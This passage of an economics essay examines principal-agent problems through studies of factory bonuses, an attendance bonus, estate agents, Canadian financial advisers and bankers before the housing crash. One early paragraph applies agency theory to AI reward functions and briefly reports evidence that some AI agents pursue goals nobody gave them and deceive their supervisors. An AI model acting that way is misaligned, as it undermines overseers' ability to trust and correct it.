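| Selfish | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Loyal but misled | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Loyal and informed | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The owner can't tell the selfish manager from the misled one by sales or the number of customers who leave, because both sell hard and neglect everything else. If she explains what she wants, as Hendry recommends, only the misled one changes. Stopping the bonus would also tell them apart, because only the misled one would keep selling hard.

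Explanation also helps when the manager is less devoted. A manager who values the principal's money half as much as his own also chooses (1, 0) when he is misled and on the bonus. After she explains, he chooses (1, 1/2), and the surplus rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

Writers on artificial intelligence have applied agency theory to a similar problem. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, which scores their behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), treat this function as an incomplete contract. If a robot gets points for carrying boxes across a room but not for avoiding a vase in the way, it may break the vase. A human porter would walk round it, because people fill the gaps in a contract with ordinary norms. Kaltenpoth and Müller, in *Getting in Contract with Large Language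 Models* (2025), extend the comparison to companies that adopt AI systems for producing text, and say that failures often come from specifications the company got wrong without noticing. Neither account requires the agent to be selfish. However, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), emphasise evidence that some AI agents pursue goals nobody gave them and deceive their supervisors, which makes them more like the agent in standard theory.

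### Speed and quality in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested the multitask model on 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and satellite navigation devices at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian. The firms normally inspected only a sample of the products and did not record who had made each one. Workers sometimes received a bonus for quantity, worth about 40 per cent of their base pay. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every item and trace it to its maker.

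The bonus raised output by 16 per cent and the defect rate by 72 per cent. The effects depended heavily on how the firm already paid its workers.

| Usual pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +29% | +97% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No statistically significant change |

Workers on piece rates already had a reason to produce as much as they could, so the bonus changed little for them. In the version Hong and colleagues published in 2018, the trade-off between quality and quantity is again statistically significant only for workers on flat wages.

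The bonus may still benefit the firm even if it nearly doubles the defect rate. Suppose a worker on a flat wage made 100 devices a day, of which 2 were defective. With the bonus, she makes 129, of which about 5 are defective. The firm gets 26 more good devices and 3 more bad ones, so, leaving out the cost of the bonus, it gains unless each defect costs as much as about eight good devices are worth. It probably gains if the devices are cheap clocks, but it may not if they are alarms that could fail in a fire.

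Hong and colleagues say that the workers knew quality was important. They were therefore unlike the misled manager, who thinks that only the takings matter. But the workers may not have known how much quality mattered. An honest worker could reasonably have taken a large bonus for quantity as a sign that her employer now wanted more devices and would accept more defects. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody told a separate group of workers how the firm weighed quantity against quality.

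Other evidence suggests that the workers were responding to what managers could see. In an earlier experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John List in one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Hong and colleagues also describe a study of referees for an economics journal who were paid for submitting their reports on time. They became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

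The wider evidence on multitasking is mixed. According to Hong and colleagues, most earlier studies found small trade-offs or none, and experiments in Kenya and India found that performance pay for teachers improved the outcomes it rewarded without harming others. Teacher pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known example, may therefore be one of the less reliable applications of their model. Hong and colleagues suspect that many earlier studies missed the trade-off because the agents knew someone was measuring the unrewarded work.

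### A bonus for coming to work

The factory bonus at least increased what it paid for, but *When Bonuses Backfire* (Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2023) reports a bonus that reduced what it paid for. A regional manager at a German supermarket chain wanted to reduce absence among apprentices and asked the researchers for advice. They persuaded the company to test the bonus first.

The study covered 346 apprentices in 232 shops during 2018. The researchers assigned shops at random, so all the apprentices in a shop were in the same group. In one group, an apprentice earned a point for each month without unplanned absence, and every three points brought €60 to spend in the chain's shops. An apprentice could earn at most €240, more than a quarter of a typical month's pay. Another group could earn up to four extra days of holiday instead, and a control group had no scheme.

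Apprentices in the control group missed about 4.1 per cent of their working days. The money bonus raised absence by 2.2 percentage points, an increase of roughly half, or more than five extra days a year per apprentice. The true effect could plausibly range from a slight increase to a doubling. The holiday scheme had no clear effect, but only 53 apprentices took part.

Nearly all of the increase came from first-year apprentices, whose absence rose by 4 percentage points. Absence among second-year apprentices fell by about 1.3 points, a change small enough to be chance. The first-year increase continued for at least six months after the bonus ended.

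Ordinary self-interest does not explain this. An apprentice on the bonus never had less reason to come to work than someone in the control group. If he missed a day in March, he could no longer earn the point for March, but his incentive was then the same as the control group's. Alfitian and colleagues also checked whether apprentices had saved up their absences for months they had already lost, but first-year apprentices on the money bonus had fewer perfect months than those in the control group.

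The researchers think that the bonus changed what apprentices believed about absence. A new recruit may assume that everyone comes to work unless they are ill. If the company pays extra for attendance, he may infer that staying at home is common or fairly acceptable, and that coming in is a favour rather than a duty. In a survey after the experiment, apprentices who had been on the money bonus reported feeling less guilty about missing work while healthy, and less obliged to come in. Second-year apprentices already knew what the company expected, so they had less to learn from the bonus.

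This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the main result. Only 104 apprentices answered the survey, and the researchers designed these tests after seeing what had happened. Earlier field experiments with factory workers in South Africa and teachers in India found that attendance bonuses reduced absence. Most of those employees had been in their jobs much longer than the apprentices, and the Indian teachers had been missing about 35 per cent of their working days, so a bonus could hardly have made absence seem more normal.

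Unlike the principals in Kerr's cases, the company paid for what it wanted, which was attendance. Its mistake was to misjudge what the payment would lead new recruits to believe. Even so, attendance may not have been exactly what it wanted. In the survey, 74 per cent of the control group completely agreed that they sometimes came to work ill, compared with 54 per cent of those on the money bonus. A supermarket may be better off if an apprentice with flu stays away from the food, so some of the extra absence may have been good for the company.

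The random assignment shows that the bonus caused the increase in absences. Some apprentices may well have stayed at home while healthy, and they are responsible for that. But a manager who saw only the attendance records would probably have blamed lazy apprentices, and might have responded with a larger bonus.

### Voters as principals

The supermarket chain could at least measure the results of its scheme and drop it. Bryan Caplan argues in *The Red Herring of Principal-Agent Problems* that voters are much worse principals, giving politicians "grossly suboptimal incentives" and then complaining about the results.

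His example is that politicians receive the same salary however well they do. He considers three possible reasons. Perhaps their performance is too hard to judge, but then voters shouldn't use re-election as a reward either. Perhaps nobody can agree on how to weigh the different parts of the job, but then bonuses could depend on approval ratings, which let the public decide the weighting. Perhaps the important consequences take years to appear, but then bonuses could depend on those consequences. He concludes that performance pay would be a good idea but that voters are too irrational to accept it, because many of them want to think of politicians as selfless public servants.

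The multitask model gives voters a better excuse. A bonus for approval would reward whatever the public notices before the next poll, and a politician might neglect flood defences or pension reform to earn it. Caplan could correctly reply that the hope of re-election already has this effect, but a large cash bonus would strengthen it. His third proposal would avoid the problem if someone could work out, ten years later, which politician deserved credit for preventing a flood.

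Caplan is more convincing on who bears responsibility. He quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who says that experienced rulers know their subordinates respond to incentives, so the rulers are answerable for the results. For example, if a president complains that intelligence reports have been "too timid", officials may understand that he wants them to agree with him, and he can't then reasonably blame them for a misleading report.

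Voters have a better defence than a president, because each of them has little influence. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, a bad way of rewarding politicians costs each of them £100 a year, and one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of changing it. A voter who thinks only of her own £100 can expect to gain a thousandth of a penny by voting to change it, so she has no reason to study the question. If she counted everyone's losses as her own, the same vote would be worth £100 to her.

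Selfishness can therefore contribute to bad objectives even when every agent is loyal, because it gives principals a reason not to think about what they are asking for. The shop owner doesn't have this reason, because she bears the cost of a bad bonus herself.

### Does a vague objective need someone to exploit it?

A defender of the standard theory can reply that gaps in an objective are harmless until someone exploits them. If the shop owner says only "look after the shop" and pays a flat salary, a selfish manager does nothing, while an honest one tries to work out what she means.

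The honest manager still has to guess what the principal values. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she cares only about selling or only about keeping customers. He then expects a unit of either task to be worth 1/2 to her, so he chooses (1/2, 1/2). The surplus is 0.75 instead of 1, even though he has exploited nothing.

| What the owner does | Surplus with a selfish manager | Surplus with a loyal manager |
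|---|---|---|
| Gives a vague instruction and a flat salary | 0 | 0.75 |
| Names takings as the goal and pays a bonus on them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explains her full aim and pays a bonus on takings | 0.5 | 1 |

The reply is right that vagueness does much more damage when the manager exploits it, since he and the owner lose the whole surplus if he is selfish and only a quarter of it if he is loyal. But this does not apply to a precise but wrong objective. If the owner names takings as the goal, she loses just as much with a loyal manager as with a selfish one. If she can't explain her full aim, she should prefer the vague instruction when she thinks the manager is more than two-thirds likely to be loyal.

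A loyal manager might also notice that customers are leaving and ask the owner whether takings are really all she wants. The misunderstanding would then last a few weeks instead of years. Asking works well in a shop, where unhappy customers complain, but badly for the retired client who asked for "safe" investments, because his adviser may not discover for ten years that they mean different things by the word. Questions are also less useful when the principal has no doubts about her mistaken objective.

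The field evidence supports the reply more strongly than the table does. Factory workers let quality fall when managers could not trace defects to them, but workers in a similar setting kept quality up when managers could see it. If honest misunderstanding had been the main cause, whether managers could see the quality should have mattered less. The supermarket experiment is evidence against the reply, because the apprentices who stayed at home more gave up money by doing so.

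We can't always divide the blame between a bad measure and a selfish agent. When the manager is selfish and the till records only selling, half of the possible surplus is lost. A measure that recorded both tasks would recover all of it, and so would a loyal manager who knew what the owner wanted. We could therefore attribute the entire loss to either the measure or the manager's selfishness.

In practice, the owner needs to know whether it is easier to change her workers' incentives or their motives. Safelite could penalise careless work much more easily than it could find 3,000 installers who cared more about the company than about their pay.

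## Do agents know they are serving their principals badly?

An employer deciding whether to change her workers' incentives or their motives should first find out whether they know they are serving her badly. She won't learn much by asking them, because a liar and an honest but mistaken worker will both say they are doing their best. Surveys such as the Finnish study of cleaning contracts have the same weakness.

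Economists have therefore compared what agents do for their clients with what they do for themselves, which we can call the own-account test. Suppose the retired client's adviser puts his £200,000 into funds that charge 2.4 per cent a year. If she keeps her own pension in an index fund, which holds the whole market and charges 0.2 per cent, she evidently doesn't think the expensive funds are worth the money. If her pension is in the same expensive funds, she is probably sincere, though he still pays an extra £4,400 a year.

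Experts' private purchases can show what they know. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and colleagues (2015) found that pharmacists were less likely than other shoppers to buy brand-name headache pills instead of the shop's own version, and that chefs were less likely to buy branded basics such as salt and sugar.

However, an agent who chooses differently for herself than for her clients is not necessarily deceiving them, because she may take more care with her own money.

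### Estate agents selling their own homes

Many estate agents sell their own homes as well as their clients', so researchers can compare the two. In *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2005; final version 2008) examined about 98,000 house sales in the Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including 3,330 in which an estate agent owned the house.

A real estate agent has little reason to hold out for a better price on a client's house. The buyer's and seller's agents usually split a commission of 6 per cent, and the seller's agent passes about half of her share to her firm, so she keeps about $15 of every extra $1,000. Levitt and Syverson suppose that each further week on the market costs her $200 in time and advertising. The price would have to rise by $13,333 to make another week worthwhile for her, and the owner would keep more than $12,500 of that.

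They found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than comparable houses on the same block, and took 9.5 days longer to sell. At the median price of $208,000, the difference is about $7,700. An agent who waits for the higher price keeps nearly all of the extra money when she sells her own house, but only about $115 of it when she sells a client's.

Levitt and Syverson point out that if agents' own homes were simply nicer, or if agents worked harder to sell them, those homes should sell faster, not slower. Patience doesn't explain the price gap well either, because a seller would need to discount the future at 140 per cent a year to turn down an extra 3.7 per cent for waiting 9.5 days. The gap was also larger where clients knew less. It was 4.3 per cent on blocks with many styles of house and 2.3 per cent where the houses were alike. It fell from 4.9 per cent in 1992–95 to 2.9 per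 cent in 2000–02, as sellers began to look up prices on the internet.

If waiting costs an estate agent $200 a week, waiting 9.5 days costs her about $271 and earns her $115, so she loses $156. Her client gains roughly $7,200, before his own costs of waiting. She would wait if she valued each dollar of his at slightly more than 2 cents of her own. So either agents have almost no goodwill towards their clients, or they don't realise what waiting is worth, or many clients want a quick sale, or the gap is smaller than it looks.

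### What the listings add

There is good evidence that the gap is smaller. Agents tend to own larger and newer houses than their neighbours, and records of bedrooms and bathrooms leave out much of what buyers pay for. Levitt and Syverson tried to capture the rest with a short list of words from the descriptions in agents' listings. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, used a statistical method to select more than 1,000 words that each helped predict either a house's price or whether an agent owned it. In Phoenix, for example, houses whose listings mentioned granite slabs or travertine floors were more likely to be agents' own homes and also sold for more.

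They applied the method to about 106,000 sales in Atlanta and 275,000 in Phoenix. The table shows how much more agents received for their own homes. The last column gives a range of two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| City | Without the listing text | With the listing text | Plausible range with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2007–2016 | 3.3% | 1.2% | −1.2% to 3.6% |
| Phoenix, 2000–2013 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% to 2.3% |

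Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that agents do not use their knowledge to their clients' detriment. The gap in Phoenix fell by more than half but is still clearly above zero, and the estimate for Atlanta is too imprecise to rule out the original 3.3 per cent. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), also attributes the earlier results to house features that researchers had left out.

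Adjusting for the listing text may also remove too much. The word "new" was especially common in agents' own listings, apparently because they had made small improvements before selling. If an agent knows which improvements pay for themselves and doesn't tell her clients, adjusting for those improvements hides part of the effect of withholding that knowledge.

The findings on timing weaken Levitt and Syverson's case more. In both cities, agents' homes generally took no longer to sell than other people's, except in Phoenix during the crash. Levitt and Syverson had rejected the idea that agents' homes were simply nicer mainly because those homes sold more slowly in their data. In Phoenix, the gap that remained after adjusting for the text also grew from 1.0 per cent in 2000–03 to 2.7 per cent after the crash, although sellers could look up prices more and more easily.

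Other studies suggest that both sides are partly right. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* reports that sellers with an estate agent's licence received about 1.6 per cent more than others, close to the adjusted figure for Phoenix. Sellers with a licensed spouse, parent or sibling received about the same premium. Some agents therefore seem to have useful knowledge that reaches their families but not all of their clients. *Who Is "Misleading" Whom in Real Estate Transactions?* reports that in Indiana the houses that sold for less and more quickly than agents' own belonged mainly to institutions. This counts against the view that agents mislead ignorant clients, because an institution should be harder to mislead than a family. Institutions may just want to get rid of empty houses.

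The gap now seems more likely to be 1 or 2 per cent than 3.7 per cent. The smaller gap still does not show that agents lie. An agent may spend an evening deciding whether to accept an offer for her own house, then tell a client after a minute's thought that the same offer is fair. She takes more care with her own money, and the standard theory predicts this difference in effort, but she may believe what she tells the client.

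### Financial advisers who take their own advice

By contrast, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian financial advisers typically invested their own money just as they told their clients to. The sample, described in a fuller 2018 version of the article, came from two firms that sell mutual funds. It covered 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who kept personal portfolios at their firms, between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, and Canadian law did not require them to put their clients' interests first.

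| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Past-year performance of the funds they bought (percentile) | 60th | 63rd |
| Share of money in index and similar passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Average yearly charge of their funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Yearly return compared with benchmarks, after all fees and rebates | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The last row measures how far clients' and advisers' returns fell short each year of those from a mix of investments with similar risk. If that mix had gained 8 per cent, a shortfall of 3 per cent would have left clients with a gain of about 5 per cent. On £200,000, that shortfall is £6,000 a year. The advisers' figure includes the commissions they earned by selling funds to themselves. Without those commissions, their own investments did slightly worse than their clients'.

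The clients might have wanted these funds anyway and chosen advisers who agreed with them. To check this, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose advisers had died, retired or left the business. Most of these clients moved to a new adviser as part of a group, without much choice. After the move, the share of their purchases that matched the new adviser's own purchases in the same or an adjacent month rose more than fourfold. So the advisers were influencing what their clients bought.

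Several findings count against the explanation that advisers bought bad funds themselves in order to look sincere. The pretence could be profitable, since an adviser who earns commissions on £20 million of clients' money might still gain overall if she lost 3 per cent a year on her own £100,000. But clients could see her portfolio only if she chose to show it to them. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were even more expensive than the ones they shared with clients, and advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios. Advisers whose own portfolios were large relative to their clients' also invested more like their clients, although pretence would have cost these advisers the most.

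The best evidence comes from more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. Although they no longer had anyone to impress, they kept buying actively managed funds that had recently done well, and the charges they paid within each class of fund hardly changed.

These advisers were probably sincere about which funds were good. Linnainmaa and colleagues infer that banning commissions, or legally requiring advisers to put clients first, would improve advice less than governments hope, because advisers who already invest their clients' money as they invest their own would have no reason to change their advice. They suggest better training or stricter licensing, but admit that regulators would then have to decide what counts as good advice.

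### A spike after seven years

An earlier draft of the same research, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), contains evidence that conflicts of interest mattered too. The evidence concerns funds with a deferred sales charge, which held 64 per cent of clients' money. The client pays nothing when he buys such a fund, and the fund company pays the adviser about 5 per cent of the investment. If the client sells in the first year, he pays a charge of about 5 per cent, which shrinks each year and disappears after seven years.

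Once the deferred charge disappears, the adviser can gain by moving him to another fund. If the new fund also has a deferred charge, she collects a new 5 per cent commission. If it doesn't, her yearly commission typically rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent, or from $50 to $100 on an investment of $10,000.

Sales jumped at exactly seven years, when clients could sell without a penalty. Of the clients who then bought a replacement, 88 per cent chose the same type of fund, compared with 38 per cent of those who switched at other times. Some clients may have been waiting to avoid the penalty, but we would expect many of them to want their money back or a different kind of investment. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that these switches mainly served the advisers. The direct harm was often small, since only 18 per cent of the switches put the client into a fund with another deferred charge, but some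 clients must have paid extra tax.

These switches usually moved the client into much the same kind of fund, so a belief that active managers beat the market does not explain them. An adviser can therefore be sincere about which funds to buy but self-serving about when to replace them, and it may be a mistake to classify her as either an honest person or an opportunist.

In the same draft, differences in advisers' pay explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in how far their clients chased past returns. Adding the advisers' own habits raised the figure to 11.2 per cent. This is good evidence that beliefs, more than pay, explain why one adviser's clients fare worse than another's. But nearly all these advisers earned their living from commissions, so comparing them can't show how commissions affected them all. If every adviser in Canada recommended expensive funds because of commissions,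 differences in pay might still explain almost none of the variation.

### Bankers who bought houses before the crash

After American house prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, many people assumed that Wall Street bankers had foreseen the crash and kept selling bad mortgages for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at bankers' own homes. They compared 400 middle managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation (bundling loans such as mortgages into securities for investors) with 400 lawyers and 400 analysts who followed shares in other industries.

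Someone who expected house prices to collapse would sell a second home, or at least avoid buying one. The securitisation managers did neither.

| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes or more expensive homes bought | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, the difference in purchases between the managers and the analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the managers and the lawyers could plausibly be. Managers were especially likely to buy, compared with analysts, in southern California, where the boom was more extreme than in New York. Over the whole decade, the managers did worse on their house purchases and sales than either of the other groups.

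The managers had also received larger pay rises than the analysts, and people often buy houses when they have more money. This weakens the comparison only slightly, because a manager who expected the mortgage business to collapse would also have expected her bonuses to stop, and would have been foolish to rely on them to buy a bigger house. Many of the homes the managers bought in 2004–06 were on the market again by 2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

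Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. They also note that the managers were not poor borrowers with risky mortgages, so what they did with their own houses is weak evidence of what they thought of such loans. Some people who worked on mortgage securities called them garbage in emails that later came out in lawsuits. A trader could have written such an email and bought a beach house in the same week if she thought the loans in one security were terrible but expected house prices as a whole to keep rising.

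An agent's private choices are therefore good evidence only about the same decision that she makes for her principal. A Canadian adviser who buys the same fund for herself and her client is making the same judgement in both cases. The banker's decisions to buy a beach house and to sell a security involved different judgements, even though both depended on house prices. The 2013 version of the study says that its findings do not contradict evidence that bad incentives led lenders to relax their standards. The findings are evidence against a conspiracy of people who knew a general crash was coming, and they suggest that changing bankers' pay alone may not prevent the next crisis.

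### Owners who make the same mistakes

The usual remedy for managers who waste shareholders' money is to make them shareholders too. This works for the office carpet in Jensen and Meckling's example, because managers know what the carpet is worth to them.

Suppose that a chief executive wants to spend $100 million on a project that will bring in only $90 million, but she sincerely expects $120 million. If she owns 1 per cent of the company, she expects to gain $200,000 but will lose $100,000. If the board raises her share to 10 per cent, she expects to gain $2 million. The larger share makes her more eager to pursue a bad project. It also gives her more reason to check her estimate, but only if she suspects it may be wrong.

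In articles published in 2005 and 2008, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfident chief executives at large American companies in the 1980s and early 1990s by examining how they handled their own stock options. A chief executive's job, reputation and shares already depend on her company, so a prudent one will usually cash in valuable options early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed an executive as overconfident if, for example, she kept options until their last year although the share price was at least 40 per cent above the exercise price.

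Overconfident executives invested more readily when their companies had spare cash, and their odds of making an acquisition were 65 per cent higher than other executives'. When they announced an acquisition, their company's shares fell by 0.9 per cent on average, compared with 0.12 per cent for other executives' companies.

An executive might also keep an option because they enjoy risk, want to delay a tax bill, or know something good about the company that investors don't. Inside knowledge is the most serious objection, but executives who had it should have profited by waiting, and Malmendier and Tate found no sign that those who kept their options did so on average. Taxes are also a poor explanation for how investors reacted to these executives' acquisitions.

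This complicates Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia's claim that executives with valuable options become cautious. An executive may have a large profit on her options because she is too confident to cash them in, and a board that looks only at the size of the profit could wrongly conclude that she is cautious.

Full ownership doesn't remove ignorance either. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues studied 17 family-owned and family-run textile firms near Mumbai. They gave a randomly chosen group of factories five months of free consulting and the others only a one-month diagnosis. The consultants recommended 38 ordinary practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and tracking yarn stocks.

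Productivity in the first group rose by 17 per cent in a year relative to the others. Bloom and his colleagues estimated the gain in profit at roughly $300,000 a year for each factory. The owners could have earned this money earlier, and nobody else's interests prevented it. It seems they had not done so mainly because they had never heard of some of the practices and did not believe that others would be profitable. After seeing the results, they introduced the practices in their other factories too.

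The trial is small and does not test agents directly, because the owners themselves made the mistakes. But it suggests how much money honest ignorance can waste even when self-interest favours the right decision. If the owners had hired managers who ran the factories in the same way, an economist might well have blamed the managers' incentives. Distrust also held these firms back. The owners were reluctant to give much authority to managers from outside the family, partly because they feared theft, so the number of male relatives limited how far a firm could grow.

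Knowledge can also fade. When some of the same researchers returned eight or nine years later, the factories had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often after a change of manager. The factories were still better run than the comparison group.

### Beliefs that pay helps to create

An agent who passes the own-account test may still hold her beliefs because someone pays her to. Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche (2017) showed how this can happen in an experiment where participants advised clients on three investments, the riskiest of which would suit only people who enjoy risk. Without a bonus, 4 per cent of advisers recommended it. When offered a bonus for recommending it, about half did.

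Chen and Gesche then removed the bonus and asked for a second recommendation. Advisers who had previously had the bonus were still almost six times as likely as the others to recommend the riskiest investment. They were also much more likely to choose it for themselves. A researcher who saw only those personal choices would probably be right to call the advisers sincere, but would not see that the bonus had led to their sincerity.

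In experiments by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues (2020), advisers who learned of a commission before they examined the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned of it afterwards. People apparently find it easier to talk themselves into a convenient opinion than to abandon one they have already formed. An adviser could guard against this bias by choosing a fund before she looks up what it pays her.

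Incentives can bias even experienced professionals' judgement. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) asked Indian loan officers to assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers rated the same applications as less risky when their scheme rewarded them for lending and didn't penalise them much for bad loans. Cheng and colleagues accept that something like this may have happened to the securitisation managers. Their results fit equally well whether the managers' bonuses had persuaded them that house prices were safe or they had reached that view independently.

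The Canadian evidence points the other way, at least for investing habits. Some of the advisers had been clients of the same firms before they began advising. They already chased past returns and bought expensive funds then, and on average they did so slightly less once they had clients. A few may have worked for the firms in other jobs, but most can't have learned these habits from commissions.

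Pay can also influence advice without changing anybody's mind, by affecting who works as an adviser. Suppose 100 people become advisers, 50 who sincerely believe in expensive funds and 50 who sincerely believe in index funds. Commissions on expensive funds are generous, so 45 of the first group earn enough to stay, but only 15 of the second. Three quarters of the remaining advisers then recommend expensive funds. They all say what they think and invest their own money accordingly, but most clients get expensive funds because of how the industry pays.

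If a government banned commissions, none of these 60 advisers would immediately change her advice. But if equal numbers of both groups could now earn a living, the proportion recommending expensive funds would eventually fall to half. A study comparing advice before and after a ban could miss this decline if it followed only advisers who were already working when the ban began.

A firm may also deliberately hire salespeople who believe in its product, since they are more persuasive and less likely to incriminate the firm in an email. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it explains their results, because the advisers they studied were closer to franchisees than employees and the firms did little to screen them. Clients did not screen out advisers who bought high-cost funds for themselves either. Those advisers had, if anything, more clients than the rest.

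In such a firm, the conflict of interest is between the client and the people who do the hiring. Hendry's remedies would work badly there, because the firm has no reason to train its staff to doubt its most profitable products, and the client can't give guidance on something he doesn't understand.

### When equal treatment is still bad service

An adviser can also invest a client's money exactly as she invests her own and still serve him badly, because his needs differ from hers. Suppose she is 40, earns a good salary and keeps 90 per cent of her savings in shares. If she does the same for the retired client, who would do best with 50 per cent, she passes the own-account test. But at the earlier rate of £1 a year for every squared percentage point, this mistake costs him £1,600 a year. Comparing his portfolio with hers can't reveal the mistake, because she has misjudged what he needs.

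The test also works only for agents who do the same job for themselves as for others. A surgeon doesn't operate on herself, and a shop manager may not own a shop. To study such agents, researchers would need to change the agents' beliefs and see what happens.

Suppose a researcher gave a randomly chosen group of advisers clear evidence that index funds usually beat expensive funds, then tracked the advisers' own investments and their clients'. An adviser who had been honestly mistaken would move both into index funds. An opportunist might move her own money, if she had not already done so, and leave her clients' money where it was. If an adviser kept both in expensive funds, the evidence might have been unconvincing, or her income might have made her unwilling to be convinced. The researcher could test which by guaranteeing some advisers the same income whatever they recommended and seeing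 whether the evidence then persuaded them.
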